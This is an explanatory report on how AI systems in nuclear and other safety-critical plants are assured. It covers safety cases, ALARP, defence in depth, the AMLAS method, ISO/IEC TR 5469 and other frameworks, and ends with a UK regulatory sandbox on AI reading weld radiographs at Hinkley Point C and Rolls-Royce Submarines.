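# AI assurance in nuclear and autonomous systems: current industrial practice

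## What has to be shown before AI may be used in a hazardous plant

AI assurance means using argument and evidence to show that a system containing artificial intelligence (AI) is safe enough for a stated use. It matters most where a wrong output can injure people, as in nuclear plants, aircraft and road vehicles. An operator that wants to use a model to inspect welds, steer a robot or advise control room staff must satisfy itself and then its regulator that the plant stays safe when the model is wrong.

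In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report limited experience of AI in nuclear safety and security, and a good deal of research into possible uses. They describe some uses as illustrations but present none as a system in service.

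Testing, certification and corporate AI governance all contribute to assurance, but any one of them is easily mistaken for the whole. A tester runs a system on chosen inputs and counts the right answers. The count is evidence, but it doesn't show what happens in the plant when an answer is wrong. A certifier attests that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers how a company runs its AI projects, so a company could hold one while its model misses cracks in pipes. Corporate AI governance is the set of policies, committees and approvals by which a company decides what AI its staff may use and who is accountable for it. Assurance is narrower, and has to establish whether a particular system, used in a particular way in a particular plant, is safe enough, and on what evidence.

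### The safety case

In Britain, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). Condition 23 requires the licence holder to produce an adequate safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity or system is adequately safe in a given setting. Engineers call it an "assurance case" when it also covers security or the environment.

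ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against principles that ONR is now rewriting. In the consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR expects arguments to link safety claims to evidence, a layout practitioners call claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). In an invented example, a plant has a shielded cell where workers expose a strong radiation source, and the operator has added a camera with a model that recognises people.

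- Claim: nobody is inside the cell when the source leaves its shield.
- Argument: a worker searches the cell and locks it, and the camera model then checks the images and keeps the source locked if it detects a person; someone could remain inside only if both checks missed them, and neither check depends on the other.
- Evidence: records of searches and training; the model's results on images from this cell that its developers kept out of training; tests in which the source stayed locked when the model detected a person or lost power.

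The layout lets a reviewer challenge each link separately. Here the evidence might be excellent and the argument still fail, because a worker who trusts the camera may search less carefully, which makes the human check depend on the model. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn of this complacency, in which people assume that the machine is right and stop being an effective backup to it. A different search procedure might repair the argument, but more test images would not.

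A safety case should be written mainly for the operator. When ONR (2026) opened the consultation on the new principles, it said that managers need the document to make decisions and plant staff need it to do their work safely. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), Colin Tait, a deputy director at ONR, similarly described the purpose of new safety case guidance as restoring a practical tool for managing risk. If AI is used to write the safety case itself, the draft principles require the owner to check that the generated material suits its purpose and to tell the reader where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis.

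### How safe is safe enough

The legal test in Britain is whether the operator has reduced risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is "so far as is reasonably practicable", but regulators apply the same test under either phrase. An operator weighs the risk that a measure would remove against the time, trouble and cost of taking it. Since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, an employer has had to take the measure unless the time, trouble and cost are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

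Suppose that the operator of the cell relies on the search alone, that the chance of a death there is one in 100,000 a year, and that the camera would remove nine tenths of that risk. Over twenty years the camera would avert an expected 0.00018 deaths. At £2 million per death averted, roughly the value that British officials use in such appraisals, the benefit is £360. Multiplying by ten to give extra weight to safety raises it to £3,600. On these figures, the operator would not have to buy a £50,000 camera under ALARP. The nine-tenths figure is the weakest, because there is no accepted method of quantifying how often an AI component will fail.

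ONR uses thresholds to decide where such weighing deserves an inspector's attention. In ONR's draft, an individual risk of death from radiation accidents above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. If the risk is credibly estimated to be below one in a million a year, inspectors should not press for further improvements. The lower figure guides how ONR uses its time and is not a target for operators. Both figures may change, because ONR intends to update its risk framework after a government panel reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk.

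Most operators show that they have followed established good practice for the hazard, rather than doing a sum like the one above. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles drafted with industry and regulators, treats this as the normal route. AI projects mostly cannot take it. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, the safety consultancy Adelard found it hard to identify good practice for any given AI development process, because methods vary with the data and the algorithm, and any definition may soon be out of date. An operator with an AI system therefore has to argue more of its case from first principles.

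Radioactive discharges and waste disposal fall under a separate test, best available techniques (BAT), which the Environment Agency applies in England. BAT are the means by which an operator keeps the public's exposure to radiation as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. The UK government explains that BAT also takes in wider socio-economic and environmental factors, whereas compliance with ALARP depends only on the risk and sacrifice that belong to the operator's own business. An AI system that changed how a site sorts or treats waste could have to pass both tests, and it might improve the result under one while worsening it under the other, for instance if it lowered discharges but required people to do more work near the waste.

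Whichever test applies, the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, must meet it. On a licensed nuclear site that is the licensee, which cannot delegate its prime responsibility. Suppliers have their own duties, but a licensee that buys a model from a software company still owns the safety case in which the model appears, and needs to understand the model well enough to defend it. This is difficult when the supplier treats the training data as a trade secret.

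Industry representatives told the government that, under goals of this kind, they struggled to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and that the uncertainty could lead to disproportionately conservative decisions. Many of those who spoke to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a review that the government set up in 2025, wanted a fresh look at how regulators and operators interpret "reasonably practicable". *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that ONR has revised its safety case guidance and is reviewing its own processes. The government expects to finish the whole reform programme by the end of 2027 if legislation keeps pace. ONR says the reforms do not lower the standard of safety, but they may well change how much an operator has to write about a low-risk AI tool.

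### Layers of protection and grades of reliability

Nuclear engineers do not expect any device to be perfect, so they practise defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection that must all fail before harm occurs. ONR's draft follows the International Atomic Energy Agency in describing five levels. Sound design and construction prevent faults. Alarms and control systems catch abnormal operation early. Safety systems deal with faults the designers planned for, and further measures deal with severe accidents beyond that plan. Emergency response limits the harm if radioactive material escapes.

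If other layers can absorb a model's mistakes, the safety case need not prove that the model makes none. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest putting the simplest possible technology alongside the AI, so that unknown failures of the model do no harm. Conventional software can limit the range of outputs that the model passes on. A monitor, a separate and usually simpler component that checks the model's output, can block or override that output. In the shielded cell, the designers could wire the camera so that it can withhold permission to expose the source but never grant it. A false sighting of a person then delays work by a few minutes. If the camera misses someone, the worker's search can still find them, provided that the worker still searches properly.

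Sometimes an AI failure is tolerable without much extra protection. The three regulators give the example of AI taking over hazardous work in a glove box, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The risk that the machine damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. The regulators still advise designers to plan how to recover from a failure.

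Engineers also grade each safety function by how much safety depends on it. This grade, called an integrity level, sets how reliable the function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, defines four levels. A function that acts only when something goes wrong may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands at level 1, and between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 at level 4. Nuclear standards use a related scheme. IEC 61226 sorts functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety, and category A software must meet the strictest development standard, IEC 60880.

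Software fails because of mistakes in the specification, design or code, not because it wears out as a valve does. The standards therefore control the development process, requiring more review, analysis and independent checking at higher integrity levels. They assume that careful people following a disciplined process will find most of the mistakes. That assumption is harder to rely on for machine learning, and the three regulators conclude that the integrity may have to come from the architecture around the AI. In practice, the non-AI components would have to meet the required integrity level.

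### Goals in Britain, rules in the United States

ONR describes the British framework as "largely goal-setting". Parliament and the regulator state the outcome, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and makes the case that it has done so. ONR's assessment principles are mostly guidance for its inspectors, and an operator may depart from them if its approach achieves equivalent safety.

In American reactor regulation, the rules themselves contain more of the specific requirements. Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under which the NRC licenses reactors, has long limited, for example, the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius) in a calculated loss-of-coolant accident. It has also made IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems, binding on designers. An applicant shows that the plant meets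 the rule or asks for an exemption.

The contrast between the British and American approaches is a matter of degree. British operators face fixed limits on radiation doses and permitted discharges, and the NRC's regulatory guides describe acceptable methods without making them compulsory. Still, AI developers face different problems in the two countries. British rules don't prohibit neural networks, but they don't specify what evidence would be enough to justify using one. In the United States, the developer can look up the requirement but may find that its drafters had relays and conventional software in mind. In an assessment begun in 2023 and published in October 2024, NRC staff reviewed the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. They found the framework generally sufficient for AI, with some areas in need of clarification. That finding concerns whether the rules can accommodate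 AI, not how an applicant can show that a particular model meets them.

CNSC, ONR and NRC state that if one of them accepts an AI system, the others may still want to make their own assessment.

### Why machine learning unsettles software assurance

Much of the AI that nuclear firms are likely to use first is narrow machine learning, in which a model is trained on labelled examples to do one task and does not learn in use. Developers of the cell camera would collect images, label each one "person" or "empty", and let a training algorithm adjust the model until its answers matched the labels. They would check progress during training with one set of images and measure the final performance with a completely independent set. Then they would freeze the model and install it.

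A model that keeps learning in service can change its behaviour after it has been assessed, so its owner would have to show that every possible change was safe. Adelard judge this infeasible in most cases and assume frozen models for most of their analysis. Large language models, which generate text in answer to prompts, can also produce fluent statements that are false. Even a frozen model with one small task differs from ordinary software in three ways that complicate the usual methods of assurance.

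An AI component's behaviour comes from data rather than from a written specification. An ordinary safety program starts from requirements that state what it must do for each input, and reviewers trace every requirement into the design, code and tests. For a camera that uses AI to detect people, the written requirement may be no longer than "detect people in the cell". The system learns the rest from its training images, including how to treat a crouching person, a person half behind a cabinet, or an empty pair of overalls on a hook. The images are in effect the specification, and they may not match what the engineers meant. This is hard to fix by writing a fuller specification. As Adelard point out, if someone could write down the right answer for every input, they could probably do the job without AI.

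The same property makes errors hard to fix. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and test the parts it affects. If a model fails to detect crouching people, its developer adds pictures of crouching people and trains it again, but this may also change the model's output on every other image, so all the tests have to be repeated.

Testing samples only part of the input space. A greyscale picture of just 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of them look like noise and no camera will ever produce them, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. Engineers accept partial testing of ordinary equipment because similar inputs tend to give similar results. A pump that works at 40 and at 60 degrees, for example, very probably works at 50. This is not guaranteed for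 a trained model, which may recognise a person in two almost identical images and miss the same person in a third that lies between them. CNSC, ONR and NRC say it is impossible to gain significant assurance of most AI systems from testing alone.

That conclusion weakens both halves of the British method for justifying computer-based safety systems. The first, production excellence, requires developers to show that they followed good practice from specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence-building measures, is a thorough examination by people outside the development team. Adelard expects AI systems to go through both. But good practice for AI is unsettled, and following it does not remove faults from a trained model as it does from code. Outside examiners can often do little with the model except test it as a black box. Methods such as AMLAS, from the University of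 York, are intended to structure the work in a way that suits machine learning.

The third property is that a model's performance can change even when the model does not. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If the plant issues new white suits and the cell has white walls, the camera may begin to miss people it found reliably the year before. The three regulators give the example of a model that watches for fire in an auxiliary building and looks like a cheap way to monitor a room full of safety equipment, where its old test results may not hold. Retraining can restore performance, but it can also introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its latest examples. So a safety case for a frozen model needs evidence from the plant for as long as the model is in use, and someone has to decide in advance what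 drop in performance would take it out of service.

### The regulators' four boxes

How much this matters depends on what the model does. The 2024 paper by the three regulators sorts AI systems by how much autonomy the AI has and how serious the consequences would be if it failed. The paper is not formal guidance and imposes no requirements, and the regulators do not appear to have revised it. A page that the NRC updated in November 2026 still refers readers to the 2024 text, although the agency now writes "super intelligence" where the paper has "artificial intelligence". On that page, the NRC also describes follow-up work with French and German partners, which is about how regulators themselves use language-processing software, for example to classify reports of events at plants.

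| | AI informs a person who decides | AI acts, with a person supervising or with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three: a model helps engineers plan the maintenance of a safety system | Region four: an AI-optimised algorithm controls or protects the reactor |
| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region one: a model suggests turbine maintenance that engineers could drop | Region two: the same model changes the turbine schedule itself |

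The examples in the top row come from CNSC, ONR and NRC. For the bottom row they discuss a single case, a model that analyses turbine maintenance data. The table divides this case by who changes the schedule.

The columns differ in whether there is time to check the AI's output before it is used. An engineer can check a maintenance plan for a safety system before work starts, so the regulators want a robust process for verifying such output, because an unnoticed error could be serious. Nobody can check a protection algorithm's decision at the moment the reactor needs it, so either the AI must function properly or more robust systems must contain its failure. The regulators add that in some applications the consequences may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

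A system does not belong in the left-hand column just because a person is present. Adelard observe that supervision works only if the operator can recognise when to intervene and can still reach a safe state, and that companies sometimes put a human in the loop mainly to absorb liability. If an engineer approves two hundred suggestions a day without reading them, the tool is in effect making the decisions, even if it is documented as advisory.

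The turbine case shows that the rows can also be misleading. A poor turbine maintenance schedule may affect reactor safety, even though the turbine is not a reactor safety system and the problem looks commercial. Less maintenance may mean more unplanned turbine trips. A trip can shut down the reactor, and each shutdown places a demand on the protection systems, which operators are supposed to avoid stressing unduly. Someone has to trace this chain through the plant before putting the model in the bottom row, which requires knowledge of the plant as well as the model.

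## The general frameworks that firms start from

Once an operator knows how much depends on an AI system, someone has to produce the evidence for it, and several general frameworks offer a starting point. Some are meant to support a safety case and cover one model or one safety function at a time. Others cover how a company manages AI across all its projects. This section compares what each would add to the operator's file for the shielded cell from the previous section, where a camera model must keep a radiation source locked while anyone is inside.

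### AMLAS, from hazard to installed model

The most detailed method comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages of work that run alongside a model's development and end in a safety case for that model. A revised account, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), applies all six stages to a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

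At each stage the team does some engineering, records it, and fills in a ready-made argument with the details of its system. The arguments use Goal Structuring Notation, which draws a safety case as a tree in which each claim branches into smaller claims until evidence supports them. The notation serves much the same purpose as CAE. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an independent application of AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence from a full run. The method mainly suits narrow machine learning, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their main concern.

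**Scoping.** The team starts from the hazards of the whole system. It describes the system, its surroundings and the AI's role, then decides which safety requirements the AI component must meet. The output is this list of requirements, and the claim is that the component satisfies them in the defined environment.

A worker searches the cell first, and the operator relies on the camera to detect nine in ten of the people the search misses. The allocated requirement might read, "When a person remains in the locked cell, the camera component shall keep the source locked on at least nine occasions in ten." It does not mention neural networks, and a pressure-sensitive floor could also meet it. The nine-in-ten figure comes from outside the method, because Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input. A firm may take these targets from regulation, existing standards, the performance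 of the system it is replacing, or experts and users. The AMLAS argument rests on the assumption that the plant's safety analysts allocated the right requirements, which the safety case for the wider system has to justify.

**Safety requirements.** Next, engineers turn the allocated requirement into measurable requirements for the model. Under AMLAS, they always set requirements for performance and for robustness, meaning performance when the inputs differ somewhat from the training data. In the stop-sign example, the detector must find a sign in 95 per cent of video frames where one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. Paterson and colleagues then combine all three into mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. They require the model to score at least 0.90, including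 in rain, fog and glare.

Suppose that the cell camera takes ten images after the door locks, and the source stays locked if the model labels any of them "person". Someone lying unconscious on the floor produces ten nearly identical images, so a model that misses the first will probably miss the rest. A cautious engineer therefore counts the ten images as one. If the misses were treated as independent, a model that recognised people in only half of the images would be expected to miss all ten only about once in a thousand checks. The engineer writes: "The model shall label 'person' at least 90 per cent of images in which a person is visible, for every listed combination of posture, clothing, lighting and concealment." Without the last clause, a model could have a good average and still fail completely on people lying down.

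Each of the ten images in a check can raise a false alarm, so to keep false alarms below one check in 100, the model may mislabel no more than one empty image in 1,000. No model can recognise a person who is entirely hidden behind a cabinet and appears in no image. Engineers must send the part of the requirement that covers hidden people back to the system's designers, who might add a second camera.

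The output is a set of machine learning safety requirements and the results of the expert reviews or simulations that the team used to validate them. These results support the claim that the new requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones.

**Data.** The team now specifies the images it needs under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the cell, relevant images come from this type of camera at its real mounting height. One accuracy rule is that annotators label an image "person" even if only a boot is showing. Balance requires enough images of people lying down and of empty overalls on a hook.

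Completeness means covering the listed conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 for a road-sign classifier with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. The cell has only 36, from three postures, two kinds of clothing, two lighting states and three degrees of concealment, and volunteers can stage all of them with the source removed.

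The team produces three separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, along with a log of how it produced them and the results of its checks. It claims that the data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. Teams may have to compromise and explain why. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that do not apply on British roads. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain because the data contain too few real ones.

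**Model learning.** Developers choose a type of model, train many candidates and try them on the internal test data. Several may pass. One candidate for the cell might recognise 97 per cent of people in its worst combination but raise a false alarm on one empty image in 1,100, while another recognises 93 per cent and raises a false alarm on one in 5,000. Both meet the requirements, and the team has to record why it prefers one.

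The outputs are the chosen model, the internal test results and a log of the decisions behind the model. They support the claim that the model's development was sufficient. The log may also help developers decide what to change when a model fails a test.

**Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers now try to make the model fail, using data the developers have never seen. If the developers saw this data, they could train the model to pass on it without fixing the general weakness. The data should be realistic but can include a disproportionate number of hard cases, such as a white suit against a white wall under emergency lighting.

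Under AMLAS, the team decides how much testing to do and must justify the amount. Simple statistics give a minimum for the cell. A model that recognised people in fewer than 90 per cent of images would pass all of 29 independent trials less than one time in 20, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.047. So 29 trials without a miss support the requirement for one combination at 95 per cent confidence, and covering all 36 combinations takes 1,044 trials. A thousand frames of one volunteer would not be enough, because the frames are not independent. The result also would not extend to someone slumped in a position that no volunteer tried.

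For some models, the team can also use formal verification to prove mathematically that, for example, small changes to an image cannot change the answer. Paterson and colleagues say that these techniques do not yet scale to the large networks used in many industrial applications. The proofs can also be hard to relate to operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing one image tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 is little help in predicting how the model will handle rain.

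The outputs are the verification results and a log that justifies the tests and shows how the team withheld the data from the developers. Each machine learning safety requirement has its own claim that the model satisfies it.

**Deployment.** Installing a model can change it. The small computer beside the cell may store the model's numbers at lower precision than the developers' machines, so the team has to repeat its verification tests on the installed version. It also tests the whole chain, from camera to lock, against the original nine-in-ten requirement.

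The team records its assumptions about the place of use, including the camera's position, the brightness of the lamps and the colours of the walls and suits. It then arranges for a person or an automatic check to detect when an assumption fails. A simple check can keep the source locked if the image is too dark, but a manager has to know that buying new suits matters. The outputs in the 2025 version are a log of deployment assumptions, a report validating the hardware and software, and the results of integration tests. The claim is that the component still meets its allocated safety requirements once it is part of the system, and continues to meet them in use.

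The AMLAS stages form a loop. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis, in clinical trials and clinical use, that correctly found disease but marked too little of the tissue. The designers had missed this hazard, which emerged only in deployment, and the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis and to a wildfire alert. Paterson and colleagues still list as open questions how to define precise safety metrics for a model, how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. AMLAS covers only the machine learning component, and York has a companion method, SACE, for whole autonomous systems.

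### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

Functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508, is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when something goes wrong. In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on how AI fits into this discipline. The British catalogue still lists it as current. An identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. A technical report gives information rather than requirements, so a firm cannot claim to comply with TR 5469 as it could with a standard.

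The report centers on a classification scheme with two scales. One scale, the usage level, records how the AI affects a safety function. The examples below, all from the invented cell, show the range of levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | The camera model keeps the source locked |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to make its decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in the lock and alerts a technician |
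| B1 | Used only in development, with automated decisions possible in the function developed | A tool generates part of the lock's control logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool suggests test cases for the lock |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A scheduling model changes how often workers enter the cell |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, with no effect | A model on an isolated computer counts items passing through |

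The technology class records how well engineers can justify the AI using known methods. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. In Class III, engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods. One component may contain elements of different classes. For example, the ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

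A firm uses the AI's class and usage level together to determine which requirements apply. For Class I, it applies the existing standards. For Class II at levels A1 to C, it has to assemble a set of requirements appropriate to the usage level. For Class III at those levels, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report. At level D, the existing standards suffice for every class because the separation provides the protection. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning in service.

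The level depends on what the safety case claims as well as on the equipment. If the operator of the cell needs the camera's nine-tenths reduction to make the risk acceptable, the model is at level A1. If the operator can show that the search alone is good enough and the camera is clearly an extra, the same model may fall to level C, but the operator then cannot count the camera's benefit when justifying the risk.

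For Class II technology, the team selects the properties that the AI needs for safety, sets acceptance criteria for them and chooses methods that can show the system meets them. These properties include transparency, resilience to malicious inputs and the ability to cope with a changing environment. Protective measures can include monitors and redundant components of different designs. The firm then has a reasoned classification, along with test and design evidence for each property. Any reliability target for the lock still comes from IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it.

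ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. They planned a single document and later divided it into requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, the requirements part covers AI within safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI as a tool for designing and verifying safety functions. Firms are to use it with the functional safety standards that already apply to them. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance part has nearly the same scope but also covers, in general terms, how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

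The specification, part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is well advanced but was still in draft in spring 2026. Its project record shows that comments on the committee draft closed on 11 April. A firm that designs to the draft may have to rework its case if the draft changes.

### Ten pillars for managers

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, takes a broader and less technical approach in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The working group behind it included former inspectors from ONR and the Health and Safety Executive, and the IET describes the intended readers as senior managers who are not specialists. The guide sets out ten "pillars of assurance":

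- hazard analysis and risk assessment
- specification and architecture
- data
- machine learning
- verification, validation and assurance
- security
- algorithmic behaviour
- human factors
- maintenance and operation
- legal and ethical considerations.

The pillars are topics that an assurance case has to address, not steps in a procedure. The guide maps them onto the phases of the IEC 61508 lifecycle, from concept to decommissioning, so that a firm can see where to add AI questions to work it already does. Some pillars, security in particular, apply to every phase. The pillars can also conflict, and the IET expects the assurance case to deal with the conflicts.

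In hazard analysis, engineers commonly examine a function using prompts such as "none", "too much", "too late" and "opposite". For the cell, "too late" would uncover the case in which the camera recognises a person just after the source has left its shield. The IET suggests that teams also consider failures peculiar to AI, including distribution shift and model uncertainty, and that a data scientist join the discussion. It points out that an AI component outside the safety system can still raise risk by placing more demands on that system, and that the AI will often need a rule-based monitor.

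A firm that works through the pillars produces a list of considerations and its answers to them. It has to get the evidence for those answers elsewhere, for example from AMLAS or ordinary functional safety work. The IET says that following its guidance alone may not be enough to comply with the law, and that in 2024 there was no agreement on what process would be sufficient.

### Frameworks for managing AI

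An appendix to Adelard's report for ONR covers TR 5469, the IET's guide and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so adopting it involves different work from following the other two. A company sets up a management system for AI, much as it might already have one for quality. Senior managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of AI systems and their effects on people and society, choose from the 38 controls in an annex, justify any they leave out, and keep records. The company audits itself, its managers review the results, and an outside body can certify the system.

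An auditor visiting the operator of the shielded cell would want to see who approved the camera model, how the company assessed its risks, how it manages the supplier and how it handles fault reports. These records can support a safety case, for example by showing that nobody can install a retrained model without a new approval, but they would not establish that the model recognises nine in ten people on the floor. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable AI risk.

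The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, culture and accountability. *Map* covers establishing an AI system's context and who could be harmed. *Measure* covers choosing metrics and testing the system. *Manage* covers deciding what to do about the risks, including whether to deploy the system at all.

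NIST wants firms to weigh safety alongside security, privacy, fairness, explainability and other qualities. For the cell, a firm using the framework would identify the workers at risk, select measures such as the miss rate and document its decision. The firm could examine an individual system in some depth. But NIST deliberately does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It says development and deployment should stop when risks are unacceptable, and leaves the firm, its regulators and the law to decide when that is.

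The UK government's general guidance is broader still. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an introduction to AI assurance for organisations in any sector, such as a bank checking a lending model or a council buying a chatbot. The guidance describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and presents techniques ranging from risk assessments and bias audits to conformity assessment and formal verification. It links these to five principles for regulators: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision.

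A nuclear operator could use this guidance to explain to its board why it needs independent evidence, or to ask a supplier better questions. However, the guidance gives no method for deriving a miss rate from a hazard and has no equivalent of an integrity level. It also uses "assurance" more broadly than a safety case does, to include properties such as fairness even when nobody's physical safety is at stake.

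### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Scope | Unit assessed | Evidence required | Threshold for acceptable safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Safety of machine learning components, mainly those trained offline on labelled data | Model, in the context of its system | Requirements, data sets, development log, independent test results, deployment checks and a safety argument | No. The firm supplies the risk target |
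| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in, around or used to develop safety functions | System and its AI elements | Informative only: classification by use and technology, with evidence for selected safety properties | No. Existing functional safety standards supply reliability targets |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | As TR 5469, with requirements, guidance and examples | System and its AI elements | Not final; for use with existing functional safety standards | Not final |
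| IET's ten pillars | AI in safety-related systems, at management level | System and its AI components | Reasoned answers under ten headings, integrated into the assurance case | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI across a company or part of it | Organisation | Policies, risk and impact assessments, controls, audits and management reviews | No. The organisation sets its own risk criteria |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary management of AI risks of all kinds | Organisation and system | No fixed set; records of context, measurements and decisions | No. NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance |
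| UK government's introduction to AI assurance | Trustworthiness of AI in any sector | Organisation, system or model, depending on the technique | No fixed set; techniques to suit the use | No |

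## Reading weld radiographs at Hinkley Point C and Rolls-Royce Submarines

A firm cannot tell from any of these frameworks how often its model must be right, or whether its test images are good enough to prove it. Between September 2025 and March 2026, British regulators and nuclear firms discussed such questions in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies explore how to justify a new technology before anyone seeks permission to use it. The sandbox considered a system that looks for defects in radiographs (X-ray or gamma-ray images) of welds. The system was still in development, and the participants discussed a mock assurance case.

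### Seven months in the sandbox

ONR led the project with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. The weld application came from Rolls-Royce Submarines, which builds reactors for the Royal Navy, and NNB Generation Company (HPC), which is building the Hinkley Point C power station in Somerset. Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services brought applications in radioactive waste. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the project's summary report, also credits TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, and the University of York, whose AMLAS method the participants studied in one session.

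ONR had explained its choice of welds in its funding bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025). A new reactor needs a lot of welding, and AI is good at recognising patterns. ONR also wanted to move the discussion gradually from tools with little autonomy and little effect on safety towards the centre of the regulators' four-box diagram, where both are greater.

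The government announced the funding on 4 September 2025. The project launched with a meeting on 7 October (ONR, 2026, response to a freedom of information request) and closed on 31 March 2026. Each application went through a two-hour online workshop on the technology, a half-day online session to define the problem and draft the case, and a one-day meeting in person. At the in-person meeting, regulators and firms worked on fragments of the case in detail, identified the evidence each fragment would need, and used ALARP and BAT to compare AI with the conventional method.

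The mock case used the CAE layout and rested on three claims:

- the requirements for the system are sufficiently defined
- the system meets the requirements initially
- the system meets the requirements in the future.

The findings are not a formal regulatory position. A separate team of inspectors would assess any real application, and the industrial partners had only limited input to the published text because time was short. At the launch, ONR told participants that the work did not endorse any technology or offer a short cut through existing processes. ONR concludes that, in a few days of discussion, nobody identified a fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with British regulation. This does not show that the weld system can meet its requirements. ONR gives a performance target for the system but no test results. Its other findings, on skills and supplier contracts,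 apply well beyond welding.

### Two models and a radiographer

To inspect a weld, a radiographer puts a radiation source on one side of the metal and a film or digital detector on the other. More radiation passes through where metal is missing, so a gas bubble shows as a dark spot. The partners want to find pores (small bubbles), wormholes (longer gas channels) and lack of fusion (where the weld metal has not joined the metal beside it). Any of these defects could lead to a leak of radioactive material. At present, a person reads the films.

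In the proposed workflow, one model sorts the films into "cleared" and "with defects", and another then grades the defects as "actionable" or "acceptable". Both are narrow machine learning models developed in-house. ONR estimates the benefit to a typical new-build project at roughly £20 million.

ONR describes the radiographer's role in two ways. In the problem statement, a qualified radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect, and so corrects the false alarms, but reviews the cleared films only periodically. In the summary of the application, the radiographer "would only sample review the AI decisions", which seems to include decisions about defective films. If so, most false alarms could go straight to the welders for repair.

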